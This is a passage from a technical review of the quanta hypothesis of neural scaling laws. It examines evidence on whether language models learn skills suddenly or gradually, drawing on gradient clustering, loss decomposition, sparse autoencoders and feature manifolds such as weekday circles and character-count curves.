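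Wang and colleagues argue that the pulses have nearly the same shape whatever the learning time or type of text. They compared the average pulse for each of seven types of text with the overall average. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for curves of identical shape, was at least 0.999 for every type.

This isn't decisive, because cosine similarity ignores a pulse's height and isn't very sensitive to its width. Two sigmoid pulses score 0.91 even if one is twice as wide as the other. Averaging removes further differences. Tokens from English factual text had a median sharpness 16% below the overall median. Two single pulses that differed by this much would score 0.994, yet the average pulse for these tokens scored 1.000. The groups may contain similar mixtures of fast and slow drops, and their averages would then agree however much the tokens within them vary.

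Fast drops also contribute more to the height of the average pulse at its centre. If two tokens improve by the same amount but one does so ten times as quickly, the faster one accounts for 91% of that height. A minority of tokens whose loss jumps between neighbouring checkpoints, through learning or noise, could therefore make the average pulse narrow in every group.

For the arithmetic task, Wang and colleagues broke the aligned pulses down into a few basic shapes and found that one shape accounted for 86% of the total energy (the sum of squared values). The pulses could still differ greatly from one another. For example, one shape would also account for 86% if half the pulses were four times as wide as the other half and both halves had equal energy.

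### Later drops should take longer

A shared pulse would be a problem for the quanta hypothesis if it were real, because the original theory assumes that learning speed is proportional to use frequency. Nam and colleagues, whom Wang and colleagues cite as a precedent for using sigmoids, worked out what this means for the width of each transition. In their model, a skill with use frequency p_k reaches a fraction r of its full strength after time t:

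r(t) = 1 / (1 + (1/r₀ − 1) e^(−c p_k t))

Here r₀ is the fraction at the start and c is a constant that includes the learning rate. The skill reaches half strength at t = ln(1/r₀ − 1)/(c p_k), and the transition from 10% to 90% takes 4.4/(c p_k). Both times are proportional to 1/p_k, so a skill that is a tenth as common takes ten times as many steps to reach half strength, and its transition also lasts ten times as long. If r₀ is 1%, the transition takes almost as long as reaching half strength.

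All these transitions have the same width on a logarithmic axis, so the late ones are much wider on a linear axis. *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (2021), an earlier study that fitted sigmoids to learning curves for words, recorded learning times on a logarithmic scale. Wang and colleagues' formulas shift a pulse of fixed width along a linear axis. Their shared pulse and the 1/p_k rule therefore can't both be right over a wide range of learning times.

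Some of their other results also count against the rule. Code had the latest average learning time but the highest median sharpness, 14% above the overall figure. In the first arithmetic experiment, sharpness showed no strong trend with learning time, but all lengths were equally common, so the rule about frequency hardly applies. The second version is stronger evidence because the pulses still looked similar when length 1 was 100 times as common as length 10.

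There are several ways to explain a constant width without giving up sudden learning:

- The network may learn skills one after another in equal times, as in the domino model.
- A late skill may have to wait for an earlier one and then form quickly.
- Late skills may start out weaker, which lengthens the plateau but not the drop. This can't do much by itself, because delaying a skill tenfold would mean lowering r₀ from 1% to about 10^(−20).

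The constant width may instead come from the fitting and averaging. For real text, Wang and colleagues compare the average pulses of 40 groups of tokens sorted by learning time. Plotting each token's width against its learning time, with error estimates for both, would be a better test.

### A token is not a skill

Even if we knew exactly when a model learned to predict each token, it would be unclear how many skills the model had learned, or when, because tokens and skills don't match one to one.

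A single sigmoid also allows only one main drop. In *Babysit A Language Model From Scratch*, Ma, Wang and Chai (2024) averaged the loss over many occurrences of each word. The curves levelled off partway down, at about the loss of a model that knew only how common the word was. Ma and colleagues called a single sigmoid unreliable for such curves and fitted two joined together. Single tokens may behave differently, but Wang and colleagues' method would still give a token with two real drops only one learning time, either at the larger drop or between the two.

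Wang and colleagues argue that learning times should follow a power law. Like Minniti and colleagues, they start from a hierarchy of increasingly specialised patterns, and they assume that more specialised patterns take longer to learn. A token becomes easy once the model has learned the last pattern needed to predict it. They conclude that if the learning times of patterns have a heavy-tailed distribution, those of tokens do too.

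The distribution of learning times for tokens can look quite unlike the one for skills, because text uses some patterns more often than others. In the quanta theory with α = 0.4, the number of skills a network has learned grows as S^0.71 with training steps S, while the share of tokens whose skill it hasn't yet learned falls as S^(−0.29). If the network has, say, 100 skills at step 1,000, it has about 520 at step 10,000, but the share of unlearned tokens falls only by about half. In this example, the network learns most of the skills late even though it learns most of the tokens early. Learning times also don't show whether two tokens that improved at the same step did so because of the same skill.

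## Searching trained networks for the skills

To test the quanta hypothesis directly, a researcher would find the skills inside a trained network, count how many predictions use each one, and check whether the counts fall as a power law. Counting requires a rule for deciding when two predictions use the same skill, and the attempts so far differ mainly in that rule.

### Grouping tokens by their gradients

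Michaud and colleagues used gradients to look for the skills. The gradient of the loss on a token lists how sensitive that loss is to each parameter. Suppose a network uses one set of parameters to continue numbered lists and another to close brackets. The gradients for two list numbers should then be large for the same parameters and point the same way, while the gradient for a closing bracket should barely overlap with either.

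The method has four steps:

1. Compute the gradient for each token and scale it to length one, so that only its direction matters.
2. For every pair of tokens, compute the cosine similarity c, which is 1 if the gradients point the same way and 0 if they are unrelated.
3. Convert it to 1 − arccos(c)/π, which runs from 0 for opposite gradients through one half for unrelated ones to 1 for identical ones.
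4. Apply spectral clustering, a standard algorithm that treats the similarities as links between tokens and cuts the tokens into a chosen number of groups, keeping strong links inside the groups.

Michaud and colleagues applied this to the smallest Pythia model in their study, which has 19 million parameters outside its embeddings. They chose 10,000 tokens that the model predicted with at least 90% probability. If a model can't predict a token, it has no working mechanism to find. They also expected well-predicted tokens to be monogenic more often than others, which matters because the method puts each token in exactly one group.

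With 400 groups, many but not all of them made sense. One contained the next number in a sequence, whatever that number was. Another contained newlines in text with fixed-width lines, where the model has to recognise that the line is nearly full. Most groups consisted of a single repeated token, usually in contexts where it came next for the same reason. In a model trained on short children's stories, one group was "time" after "Once upon a", and another contained nouns mentioned earlier in the story.

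*What do Language Models Learn and When?* objects that this kind of search identifies quanta only after the fact, and that the results often don't correspond to interpretable skills. The method also struggled with induction, the best-documented sudden skill in language models. Michaud and colleagues left out tokens that the model could predict by copying a three-token sequence from earlier in the text. Such tokens are very common and might have crowded out other skills, but early experiments had also failed to group them together. If the method splits up induction, which helps predict thousands of different tokens, it may split up other general skills too.

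### How steeply the group sizes fall

If each group is a quantum, its size should be proportional to how often the quantum is used. A plot of size against rank on log-log axes should then have a slope of −(α+1). Michaud and colleagues took α to be 0.083, the exponent they had measured for Pythia, so they expected a slope of −1.08. Nobody knows the right number of groups, so they repeated the clustering with many different numbers, plotted all the curves together, and measured the slope of the envelope. It was about −1.24 between ranks 100 and 1,000. They put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more and concluded that the slope was very roughly compatible with the theory.

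They had tried the method on two problems with known answers. On multitask sparse parity with α = 0.4, the true slope was −1.4, but the method gave about −1.1. The other problem used simulated gradients, scattered at random around a different average for each of 1,000 subtasks. When they varied the true slope, the measured slope followed it with an error of about 0.2.

An error of 0.2 in the slope of −1.24 is large relative to α, which is the slope's magnitude minus one and so could range from 0.04 to 0.44. Halving the reducible loss would take 5 times as many quanta if α were 0.44, and 33 million times as many if it were 0.04. The expected slope of −1.08 is also doubtful, because it relies on an exponent of 0.083 from a fit without a floor on the loss. The Chinchilla refit's exponent of 0.35 would imply a slope of −1.35, which is closer to the measured value. If clustering made the slope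 for language too shallow by as much as it did for parity, the true slope would be about −1.5.

The sample was also very small for measuring the slope. If the model had learned exactly 1,000 quanta with α = 0.083, the hundredth quantum would account for about 12 of 10,000 tokens and the thousandth for about one. The measured slope would therefore describe groups of a few tokens each, where the clustering algorithm's biases could matter as much as the text.

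### More tokens, but fewer groups in larger models

In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) searched a much larger sample of 780,000 tokens, using a 14-million-parameter Pythia model. They randomly shifted the parameters around their trained values many times. For each token, they measured how changes in each attention head coincided with changes in that token's loss relative to the average loss. This gave each token a profile with one number per head, and they grouped tokens with similar profiles.

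They found 510 groups. Asterisks for multiplication and asterisks for emphasis were in different groups, while "will", "must", "should" and "would" shared a group. In most of 30 randomly sampled groups, a single theme described more than 90% of the tokens. Newlines in text of limited width again formed a group, so this skill turned up in two models under two different rules. About half of the groups also matched features that sparse autoencoders, another tool for decomposing networks, had found in a larger Pythia model.

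The number of groups is harder to trust. Larger Pythia models yielded only 241 to 358, although under the quanta hypothesis a larger model has all the quanta of a smaller one plus more. Gordon and colleagues suspect that the method, not the models, explains the low counts. When they recomputed the profiles in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, the small model's groups remained clustered, but distances between profiles get noisier and sampling gets harder as models grow. Their algorithm also rejects the dense mass of tokens that doesn't separate clearly from its surroundings, so the groups don't cover the whole text.

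A group of examples doesn't show how the network makes the predictions. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) traced thousands of circuits for behaviours that an automatic search had found. According to Gordon and colleagues, that search used gradient clustering. But even with a circuit for every group, we wouldn't know how many skills there are, since two groups might share most of their circuits.

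### Splitting the loss by direction

A method that puts each token in one group can't reveal that a prediction depends on several skills. Kangaslahti and colleagues avoid this restriction with POLCA (projection-oriented loss change allocation), their method of splitting each token's loss by direction in parameter space. Between two checkpoints, one direction's share of the change is approximately

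change ≈ s m + ½ c m²

where m is the distance that the parameters moved in that direction, s is the slope of the token's loss along it, and c is the curvature. If the parameters move by 0.02, the slope is −5 nats per unit and the curvature is 40, the movement lowers the token's loss by 0.092 nats. Adding up these changes over training gives a separate curve for each token and direction. A token whose total loss falls smoothly may have a sharp drop along one direction early in training and along another much later.

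Their addition experiment used a transformer with 9 million parameters. Every 200 steps, Kangaslahti and colleagues found the direction in which the average loss curved most, apart from those already on their list, until they had 50. They then followed 5,000 output digits from 1,250 sums and grouped them separately for each direction, so one digit could belong to several groups. Here is how well several ways of splitting the loss isolated digits that require a carry, and how often they revealed a breakthrough after step 1,000, when the average loss had levelled off:

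| How the loss was split | Highest share of carries in any group | Groups with a late breakthrough |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 51% | 0% |
| By individual parameters | 79% | 2% |
| By random directions | 90% | 3% |
| By directions of high curvature | 97% | 36% |

The group with 97% carries also contained about three quarters of the relevant carries, excluding digits that the clustering had set aside as outliers. But random directions isolated carries nearly as well, so carrying doesn't seem to belong to one particular direction, which makes it hard to equate a direction with a skill. High-curvature directions have a large advantage only in the last column, where the results depend on what counts as a breakthrough.

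For English, Kangaslahti and colleagues trained a model with 40 million parameters on Wikipedia and followed 12,600 tokens along 30 directions. They discarded four directions along which the average loss had risen. Of the remaining 26 directions, 22 had at least one group with a simple grammatical label, which required that at most two parts of speech cover 70% of the group. One group contained "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. This is a low bar for a direction, since its other groups may have no clear theme. However, some groups without a grammatical label may represent skills that parts of speech can't describe.

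Along one direction, when the loss fell on noun phrases that rename the noun before them, it rose on similar-looking phrases, such as items in a list, and vice versa. The rise was usually smaller than the fall. The same change therefore helped on some tokens and hurt on others, as induction heads can also do.

### Telling a breakthrough from noise

Training tends to oscillate along directions of high curvature, which makes sudden learning harder to find there. POLCA therefore applies several filters. It drops directions along which the average loss doesn't fall over the run. For each remaining direction, it drops tokens whose loss rises, which removed nearly half of the digits in the arithmetic task and just over half of the English tokens. It also requires at least 150 tokens to change together for arithmetic and 300 for English, and sets aside the outliers.

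To date a breakthrough in a curve f, Kangaslahti and colleagues look for the time t that maximises

[f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)]

with Δ equal to 100 steps. This is the point where the slope increases most. They took the formula from Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, who used it for test scores, where it marks the start of a rapid improvement. For a falling loss, the same formula as written marks the point where a drop levels off.

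A curve of pure noise still has a sharpest bend, and over 10,000 steps that bend has about a 90% chance of coming after step 1,000. A group of such curves would count as a late breakthrough. Judging by the 3% figure for random directions, noise doesn't usually pass all the filters. But random directions may oscillate less than high-curvature ones, so the comparison doesn't rule out noise in the high-curvature directions.

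Training the same model again with another seed would be a better check. A real skill, unlike a chance fluctuation, should bring together the same kinds of token at a similar stage in both runs. Kangaslahti and colleagues report no such comparison.

Chen and colleagues studied a single skill by training three BERT models, which fill in missing words, with different seeds. In all three, attention heads that focus on grammatically related words appeared within the same brief window. When they penalised this kind of attention throughout training, the later jump in grammar scores didn't happen. This is much stronger evidence for one sudden skill than a group of tokens can provide, but the researchers had to know what to look for.

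The penalty also unexpectedly produced a different sharp drop in the loss, earlier in training. Chen and colleagues attribute this drop to a competing strategy that the grammatical attention normally suppresses. Skills are harder to count if blocking one can let another emerge.

### Rebuilding a small network from its training

Minniti and colleagues went further than grouping predictions and built a working model out of the units they found. Their original network turned digits into English number names, such as 42017 into "forty two thousand seventeen". It was a three-layer transformer with 29,196 parameters, and they trained it for 5,000 steps on 300 numbers of up to six digits.

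For each word that the network had to predict, they calculated how much each stretch of training lowered the loss, using the slope of that word's loss along the update for the whole training set. This gives a table for each layer, with one row per predicted word, e, and one column per stretch of training, t. They approximated the table as a sum of units:

P(e, t) ≈ a₁(e) ρ₁(t) + a₂(e) ρ₂(t) + …

Here a is 1 if the word uses the unit and 0 if it doesn't, and ρ is the non-negative progress that the unit brings in each stretch. A word can use several units. Minniti and colleagues added units one at a time until the next would have explained less than 3% of the squared variation in its layer's table, which gave them 13 units.

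The formula requires each unit to be either used or unused, but a unit could still have developed gradually, with a low, wide ρ. Instead, three units made nearly all their progress in the first recorded stretch, and the others made theirs at separate times between about steps 250 and 1,500. The step-like pattern is therefore an empirical result, though it comes from 13 units in a single run.

The all-or-nothing rule considerably reduced how much the units could explain. On words left out of the fit, they explained 45 to 53% of the squared variation, depending on the layer, while a standard decomposition with equally many components but without the rule explained 75 to 79%. Updates also sometimes made a word's prediction worse. These negative effects made up about a fifth of the total, and the units cannot represent them because they only allow for improvements.

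Minniti and colleagues then trained a second model from these units, with 36% as many parameters as the original. Given the correct preceding words, the two models chose the same next word 84.7% of the time. The second model used an average of about 4.7 units per prediction. For 346, both models wrote the correct name, and the second used between three and seven units for each output. But when the models had to write whole names unaided, the original got 70.3% of 300 unseen numbers right and the second only 45.7%, since one wrong word makes the whole name wrong.

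Some of the parts were easy to describe, such as one that became active after the word "hundred". Minniti and colleagues found no part that reliably handled zeros inside a number, as in 3002, although the network may spread that ability over several parts. The original network also generalised worst on numbers with zeros inside them.

They acknowledge they haven't checked whether the same units would appear in another training run, or whether changing a unit in the rebuilt model predicts the effect of a matching change in the original. Number names are also far simpler than ordinary text, because a short, known procedure produces all of them.

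### What counts as one unit

These methods don't measure the same thing, even though each can describe its results as skills or quanta.

| | Gradient clustering | POLCA | Number-naming study |
|---|---|---|---|
| A unit is | a group of tokens with similar gradients | a group of tokens whose losses change together along one direction | a set of predictions that improve together, with a learning curve |
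| Units per token | one | several, but at most one per direction | several |
| What sets the number of units | the researcher's choice | directions and minimum group size | a threshold for variation explained |
| Evidence from training | none, only the finished model | checkpoints | checkpoints |
| Agreement across seeds | not reported | not reported | not checked |

In every case, the number of units depends partly on a setting. Lowering the threshold in the number-naming study from 3% to 1% raised the count from 13 to 22. Minniti and colleagues also wrote a program for the same task by hand, which had 20 units. Using a model based on that program to guide the training of an ordinary transformer raised the share of correct names from 84.9% to 94.7%. So a decomposition can be useful for training even if it isn't the one a network learns on its own.

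The test of the power law could still work even if the number of skills counted is arbitrary. If a method split every quantum into five equally used parts, each part would be a fifth as common and its rank number would be about five times as large, so the slope on log-log axes would stay the same. The slope changes if the method treats common and rare skills differently. Breaking common skills into many pieces while merging rare ones makes the sizes more equal and the slope shallower, which may be why gradient clustering returned −1.1 instead of −1.4 for parity.

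### Obstacles to measuring use frequencies in a large model

Rare skills are the first obstacle, because the theory depends on a long tail of them. With α = 0.083, a sample would need about 27 million tokens to include 100 uses of the ten-thousandth quantum. Gradient clustering compares every pair of tokens, and 10,000 tokens took a few hours on one processor. A sample of 27 million has about 7 million times as many pairs. Linking each token only to its nearest neighbours, as Gordon and colleagues did, avoids most of these comparisons, but each gradient in a model with 7 billion parameters still contains 7 billion numbers.

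POLCA needs curvature calculations and closely spaced checkpoints, which take a lot of computing resources for large models. Kangaslahti and colleagues think directions that are easier to compute would work nearly as well. But random directions, the easiest to compute, missed most of the late breakthroughs in the arithmetic experiment.

Predictions that use several skills would remain a problem even with more computing power. The ability to recognise that a noun should come next may help with a large share of all tokens, but a method that allows only one group per token would scatter those tokens among groups for more specific skills and miss one of the most common quanta. Methods that allow several units per token avoid this, but the frequencies with which the units are used add up to more than one. To predict loss from these frequencies, researchers would also need to know how much each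 unit contributes when others are present.

The choice of tokens can distort the frequencies too. Gradient clustering used only tokens that the model already predicted well, and left out many that it could copy, so the size of a group is the skill's share of these tokens rather than of ordinary text.

Even accurate frequencies wouldn't show that the skills are all-or-nothing, because clustering also divides a continuous range into groups. For example, to predict a newline in fixed-width text, a model has to track how much of the line is left. It could get better at this gradually during training, and the newlines would still form a single cluster at the end.

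## Evidence that features are learned gradually or vary continuously

Training can build up a skill long before the loss changes, and some of the quantities that networks represent vary continuously, so they have no obvious smallest unit. Both make it less clear that a network either has a skill or lacks it, as the quanta hypothesis holds.

### Hidden progress on sparse parity

Sparse parity is the standard example of sudden learning. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) found evidence against blind search during the plateau before the loss drops. If the parameters changed at random until they picked out the right bits, some runs would finish early by luck, but none did in a million runs. Learning time also depended much more on the network's starting parameters than on the choice of training examples.

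Their explanation is that the gradient points weakly towards the right bits from the first step. If each bit is +1 or −1, the parity of two bits is their product. For example, a neuron might add up 101 bits with equal weights and be active when the total is positive, while the correct answer y is x₁x₂. With a simple loss that rewards agreement with y, the update to bit i's weight is proportional to the average of y xᵢ over the inputs that activate the neuron. For bit 1, y x₁ equals x₂, because x₁ squared is 1. Most bits are +1 when the neuron is active, so x₂ averages about 0.08. For an irrelevant bit, y xᵢ is a product of three different bits, whose average is 99 times smaller. Each step therefore moves the two relevant weights further than the rest, even while the network's answers are no better than guesses.

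Barak and colleagues tracked the largest change in any weight since the start of training. It rose steadily while the loss stayed flat.

They also proved that smooth growth can produce a late jump. Their idealised network multiplies several weighted sums, each over a separate group of bits that contains one relevant bit. With three sums, the weight u on each relevant bit grows at a rate of u², while the other weights don't change. If all the weights start at 1, u equals 1/(1 − t) after time t. In groups of 10,000 bits, the irrelevant bits add noise of about 100 to each sum. Although u grows smoothly throughout, the error is still 49% when u reaches 35, after 97% of the training time, and falls to 1% by 99.6% of the training time.

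Even on parity, the plateau depends on the network. Two of the designs that Barak and colleagues tested had 100 or 1,000 hidden neurons that raise their input to a fixed power. These networks' error fell in a roughly straight line from the start.

### What has to be discrete

A skill can lower the loss abruptly even though the weights that implement it change gradually. This is what usually happens on parity, but in the two networks without a plateau, both the loss and the weights changed gradually.

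The quanta theory requires only that the loss on each skill drop abruptly, so the weights can change gradually. Such hidden progress even supports the theory's rule that learning time is proportional to 1/p_k, because the argument for that rule assumes that every relevant example moves the weights a little.

But the number of quanta learned then doesn't fully describe a network. Just before a drop in loss, a network has most of the mechanism for a skill, yet its loss is nearly the same as that of a network that has barely started learning it. Both networks have learned the same quanta, but only the first is about to learn the next one.

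### Sparse autoencoders and feature splitting

If a network's skills were separate units, we might hope to list them by breaking down its internal activity. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a small second network that researchers train on the activity of the first. At each layer, a language model's activity on a token is a long list of numbers. The autoencoder rewrites this list as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, with a penalty for using many. Each dictionary entry is called a latent, and researchers infer what it represents from the text that activates it.

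Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, showed that if features were discrete, autoencoders would follow the same scaling law that quanta produce in language models. Suppose each feature is either present or absent and can be represented by one latent. The best autoencoder with N latents then covers the N most common features. If the frequency of the i-th feature is proportional to i^(−(α+1)), the reducible part of the autoencoder's loss falls as N^(−α). They note that this agrees with earlier work on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, in which autoencoders learned concepts roughly in order of frequency. A larger autoencoder in that work also had latents for individual chemical elements that a smaller one lacked.

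However, larger autoencoders also divide features that smaller ones already have, which is called feature splitting. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) cites a latent for base64, a way of writing data as ordinary characters. In a larger autoencoder, it became three latents, for letters, digits and encoded text.

To see how common this is, Leask and colleagues trained autoencoders with 768 to 98,304 latents on GPT-2 and inserted latents from larger ones into smaller ones. Some latents improved the reconstruction, so the smaller autoencoder had been missing information. Others made it worse because they duplicated information it already had.

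Some of the larger autoencoders' latents were combinations of simpler ones. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. Six latents can represent these, but a blue square activates two of them. An autoencoder with nine latents, one for each combination, needs only one active latent, so the penalty favours it even though it contains no new information. When Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the latents of the first, it broke a latent for "Einstein" into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". They conclude that a larger autoencoder is unlikely to yield a unique, complete list of indivisible features, and they are unsure whether such a list exists.

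This is better evidence against using autoencoders to count skills than against quanta themselves. The penalty that rewards splitting is used to train the autoencoder, not the language model. Also, a feature is something the model represents, while a quantum is a skill that lowers the model's loss, and one skill may use many features.

Splitting also means that how often latents are active doesn't show how often features are used. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath measured how often latents are active in two autoencoders for Google's Gemma models. On log-log axes, frequency fell with rank at a slope of −0.74 for the autoencoder with 16,000 latents and −0.57 for the one with 32,000. If each latent were a feature, the slope would be −(α + 1), so α would be negative. The paper takes these slopes to imply an α of about 0.5 to 0.7, which seems to confuse α with α + 1. Either way, the slope changes with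 the number of latents, so it can't be a property of the text alone.

### Days of the week in a circle

Some features may not be single directions. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, grouped latents that point in similar directions and looked at the activity each group reconstructs. In GPT-2, one group placed the days of the week around a circle in calendar order, and other groups of latents did the same for the months and for the years of the twentieth century. Researchers call such a curve or surface a feature manifold if the represented quantity varies continuously along it.

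Two larger models use these circles to calculate. Mistral 7B correctly completed 31 of 49 prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and 125 of 144 similar prompts about months. Changing only the position on the circle in the early layers altered the answer almost as effectively as replacing the whole layer's activity. GPT-2 has the circle too but completed only 8 of the 49 weekday prompts correctly, so a network can have the representation without being able to do the calculation reliably.

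The days of the week occupy only seven points on the circle, so the circle doesn't prove that the feature is continuous. Engels and colleagues found mostly empty space between neighbouring days, but the phrase "very early on Monday" shifted the activity towards Sunday. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether Llama 3.1 8B uses the space between days. When they moved an early layer's activity around the circle in equal steps, the later layers' activity changed little near each day and rapidly in between.

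Clock times shifted the model's activity around the circle of days by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Moving the activity halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted train time by at most about a minute, while an equally large move in a direction outside the circle changed it by one to two hours. When a sentence left it unclear which of two days was meant, the activity moved inwards from one of them rather than around the circle towards the other.

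On this evidence, the weekday circle is closer to seven separate states than to a continuous scale. Gupta and colleagues point out that weekdays are an easy case for this result, since there are only seven. The result also concerns what the finished model represents, so the seven states could still have formed gradually during training.

### Counting characters along a curve

The count of characters in a line of text is a better candidate for a continuous feature. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts newlines in fixed-width text, a skill that gradient clustering had put in a single group. The model has to count the characters in the current line, infer the maximum width from earlier lines, and judge whether the next word fits. If the limit is 50 characters and the line already has 42, "tin" fits and "aluminum" doesn't.

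Gurnee and colleagues averaged the model's activity for each count of characters in a line, from 1 to 150. The averages formed a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of their variation. Ten latents divided the curve into overlapping stretches, with about two active at a time. When they replaced the model's position on the curve with the position for a different count, its prediction of whether the line would break changed, so the model uses the curve.

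Several attention heads build the curve together. The five most important heads in the first layer predict the count with an R² of 0.93, and eleven heads across the first two layers raise this to 0.97. Other heads rotate the curve for the current count relative to a similar curve for the line width, which lets them detect that the line is nearly full.

Gradient clustering and the autoencoder therefore divide the same skill differently. Gradient clustering finds a single group of newlines, while the autoencoder finds ten latents for the count alone, although the underlying quantity is continuous.

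In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) argue that the basic units should be whole geometric objects rather than single directions. They found that autoencoders tend to break manifolds into fragments, and because many ways of doing this are equally good, two training runs can produce different dictionaries for the same curve. This could reconcile feature splitting with the quanta hypothesis, since the ten latents could be pieces of one quantum. But that quantum would be all-or-nothing only if the network acquired the whole curve at once.

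### Can a network acquire a curve in one step?

A model could, in principle, abruptly learn a skill that relies on continuously varying features. Small transformers that learn modular addition represent numbers on a circle, and they can go from failing on new sums to solving them within a short stretch of training. The ability to predict newlines could also appear abruptly, because an accurate character count is little use without an estimate of the line width.

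But a count can also become more precise gradually. Suppose the model's estimate of the remaining space has a normally distributed error. If the standard deviation is 20 characters, the model correctly rejects a word that is 10 characters too long 69% of the time, and one that is 3 characters too long 56% of the time. With a standard deviation of 5 characters, these figures rise to 98% and 73%. With a standard deviation of one character, the model rejects both words almost every time.

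In this example, newlines before words that are much too long become predictable earlier than newlines before words that are only slightly too long. The tokens have different learning times even though only one quantity is improving smoothly. A spread of learning times across tokens therefore doesn't show that a network is learning many separate skills.

It also isn't obvious when a network has acquired a feature of this kind. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied how language models represent the numbers from 0 to 999. In every model they examined, the representations contained repeating patterns with periods of 2, 5 and 10.

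However, a network can have these patterns without having the skill. An LSTM, an older kind of network, had a stronger pattern of period 10 than a transformer trained on the same text. But a simple classifier could read a number's last digit from the transformer's representation, and did no better than chance on the LSTM's. So the point in training when we say a network has a feature depends on whether we look for the pattern or for information the network could easily use.

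*Features have life history. And we should care* (2026) similarly reports that most of the features that later organised the model's representations were identifiable within the first 1% of training, before the model could predict text reliably. The rate at which new features formed fell about 40-fold over that period.

The evidence on the character count comes from models that can already do the task. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) measured how closely one model's activity followed an ideal helix for counts from 20 to 150. The R² was 0.69 before any extra training and 0.73 after fine-tuning on line breaking. Training the model to match the helix raised the R² to 0.93, but its line breaks were off by 7.3 characters on average, compared with 4.6 after ordinary fine-tuning. The fit to the helix can therefore vary by degree, but a closer fit doesn't guarantee better predictions.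 To find out how the skill first arises, researchers would have to measure the precision of the count at closely spaced checkpoints during the original training.

### When manifolds use up an autoencoder's latents

Manifolds also make the scaling of autoencoders harder to interpret. In simple experiments, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath trained autoencoders on points from a circle. Adding latents kept lowering the loss, because each latent could cover a shorter arc. An autoencoder might therefore use extra latents to cover a common manifold more finely instead of finding rarer features.

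They analysed this trade-off with Brill's model of how networks divide their capacity. If n latents reduce the loss on a feature to n^(−β), the best allocation gives feature i a number of latents proportional to p_i^(1/(1+β)), where p_i is its frequency. The outcome depends on whether β is larger than α:

- If β is larger, the number of features found grows in proportion to N, and the loss falls as N^(−α), as it does with discrete features.
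- If β is smaller, the number of features found grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)), and the loss falls as N^(−β).

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, for example, an autoencoder with 100 times as many latents finds only 25 times as many features. A single manifold can cause the problem. In a simulation where only the most common feature was a manifold, an autoencoder with 100 million latents found just 3 million features.

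A smooth scaling curve for autoencoders, like one for language models, could therefore come from new features or from finer coverage of old ones. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath don't know which applies in practice. On hollow spheres with six to eight dimensions, β was about 0.05, and the loss was still falling at 10,000 latents. But real features vary in intensity, which moves points towards or away from the centre. When the artificial data included this variation, the loss levelled off after about two latents per dimension. The researchers consider this the strongest argument that real autoencoders don't keep using new latents to cover old features more finely.

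### The weak quanta hypothesis

In January 2026 Michaud proposed a "weak quanta hypothesis", under which networks learn only some skills discretely. This fits the evidence much better than the original hypothesis. Under the weak version, induction heads can be a discrete skill even if the precision of a character count improves gradually, and smooth loss curves on many tokens are no longer a problem.

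If some of the improvement is gradual, the theory no longer explains the scaling law by itself. Suppose half of the reducible loss comes from discrete skills and falls as N^(−0.4), and the other half comes from gradual improvement and falls as N^(−0.2). The slope of the total starts at −0.3. By the time the number of parameters has grown 1,000-fold, the slope is −0.24, and discrete skills account for only a fifth of the remaining loss. We can't infer from either slope how often the network uses its discrete skills. The fixed relation between the exponents for parameters and data also disappears, unless the gradual part obeys it too.

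The weak version is also harder to refute, because any skill that turns out to develop smoothly can go into the gradual group, and a few well-documented sudden skills are enough to make the hypothesis true. The hypothesis would be more informative if it included a rule for predicting which skills are discrete before anyone looked at their loss curves. One candidate rule is that a skill is discrete if its parts are useless on their own. Parity mostly fits this rule, but the networks that learned it without a plateau show that architecture also matters.

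## From sudden learning in training to emergent abilities at scale

Under the quanta hypothesis, longer training, more data and more parameters all let a network learn more skills from the same ordered list. If so, a skill that appears abruptly during one training run should also appear abruptly between one model size and the next in a series of trained models. The skills a large model learns last should be the ones that slightly smaller models lack.

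In the original theory, when α is 0.4, a network needs room for 500 quanta to learn the 500th, and learning it takes about 6,000 times as many training steps as learning the first. If someone trains four models with room for 100, 200, 400 and 800 quanta, all for long enough, only the largest learns the 500th quantum, suddenly and late in its run. The three smaller models would fail a test of that skill, and the largest would get full marks. All four models learn the fifth quantum just as suddenly, so comparing the finished models wouldn't reveal the jump. Induction heads are a skill of this second kind.

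### When size changes the list

This link between time and scale holds only if networks of every size learn the same units in the same order.

The order can change if a common skill is too hard for small models. Suppose the 50th most common skill takes three layers of processing. A two-layer network never learns it, even with room for 800 quanta, while a deeper one learns it early in training. The skill then separates large models from small ones, but you couldn't predict the model size at which it appears from its frequency or from when large models learn it. Zhao and colleagues found a case like this in small transformers trained to add numbers. One-layer models were perfect on numbers as long as those in their training data, but they never managed longer ones, however wide the models were.

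Models of different sizes may also learn different skills for the same task. A small model might memorise common sums while a large one learns the procedure for adding. Both methods lower the loss on the same tokens, so a jump in performance between the two models could reflect a change of method rather than one more skill learned in the same sequence.

Finally, size may affect how fast a network learns as well as how much it can hold. In the original theory, a given quantum takes the same number of steps to learn in every network that has room for it. If larger networks learn it sooner, a small model may lack the skill only because its training stopped too early. The size at which the ability seems to emerge would then depend on how long the models were trained.

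### Why some benchmarks climb and others jump

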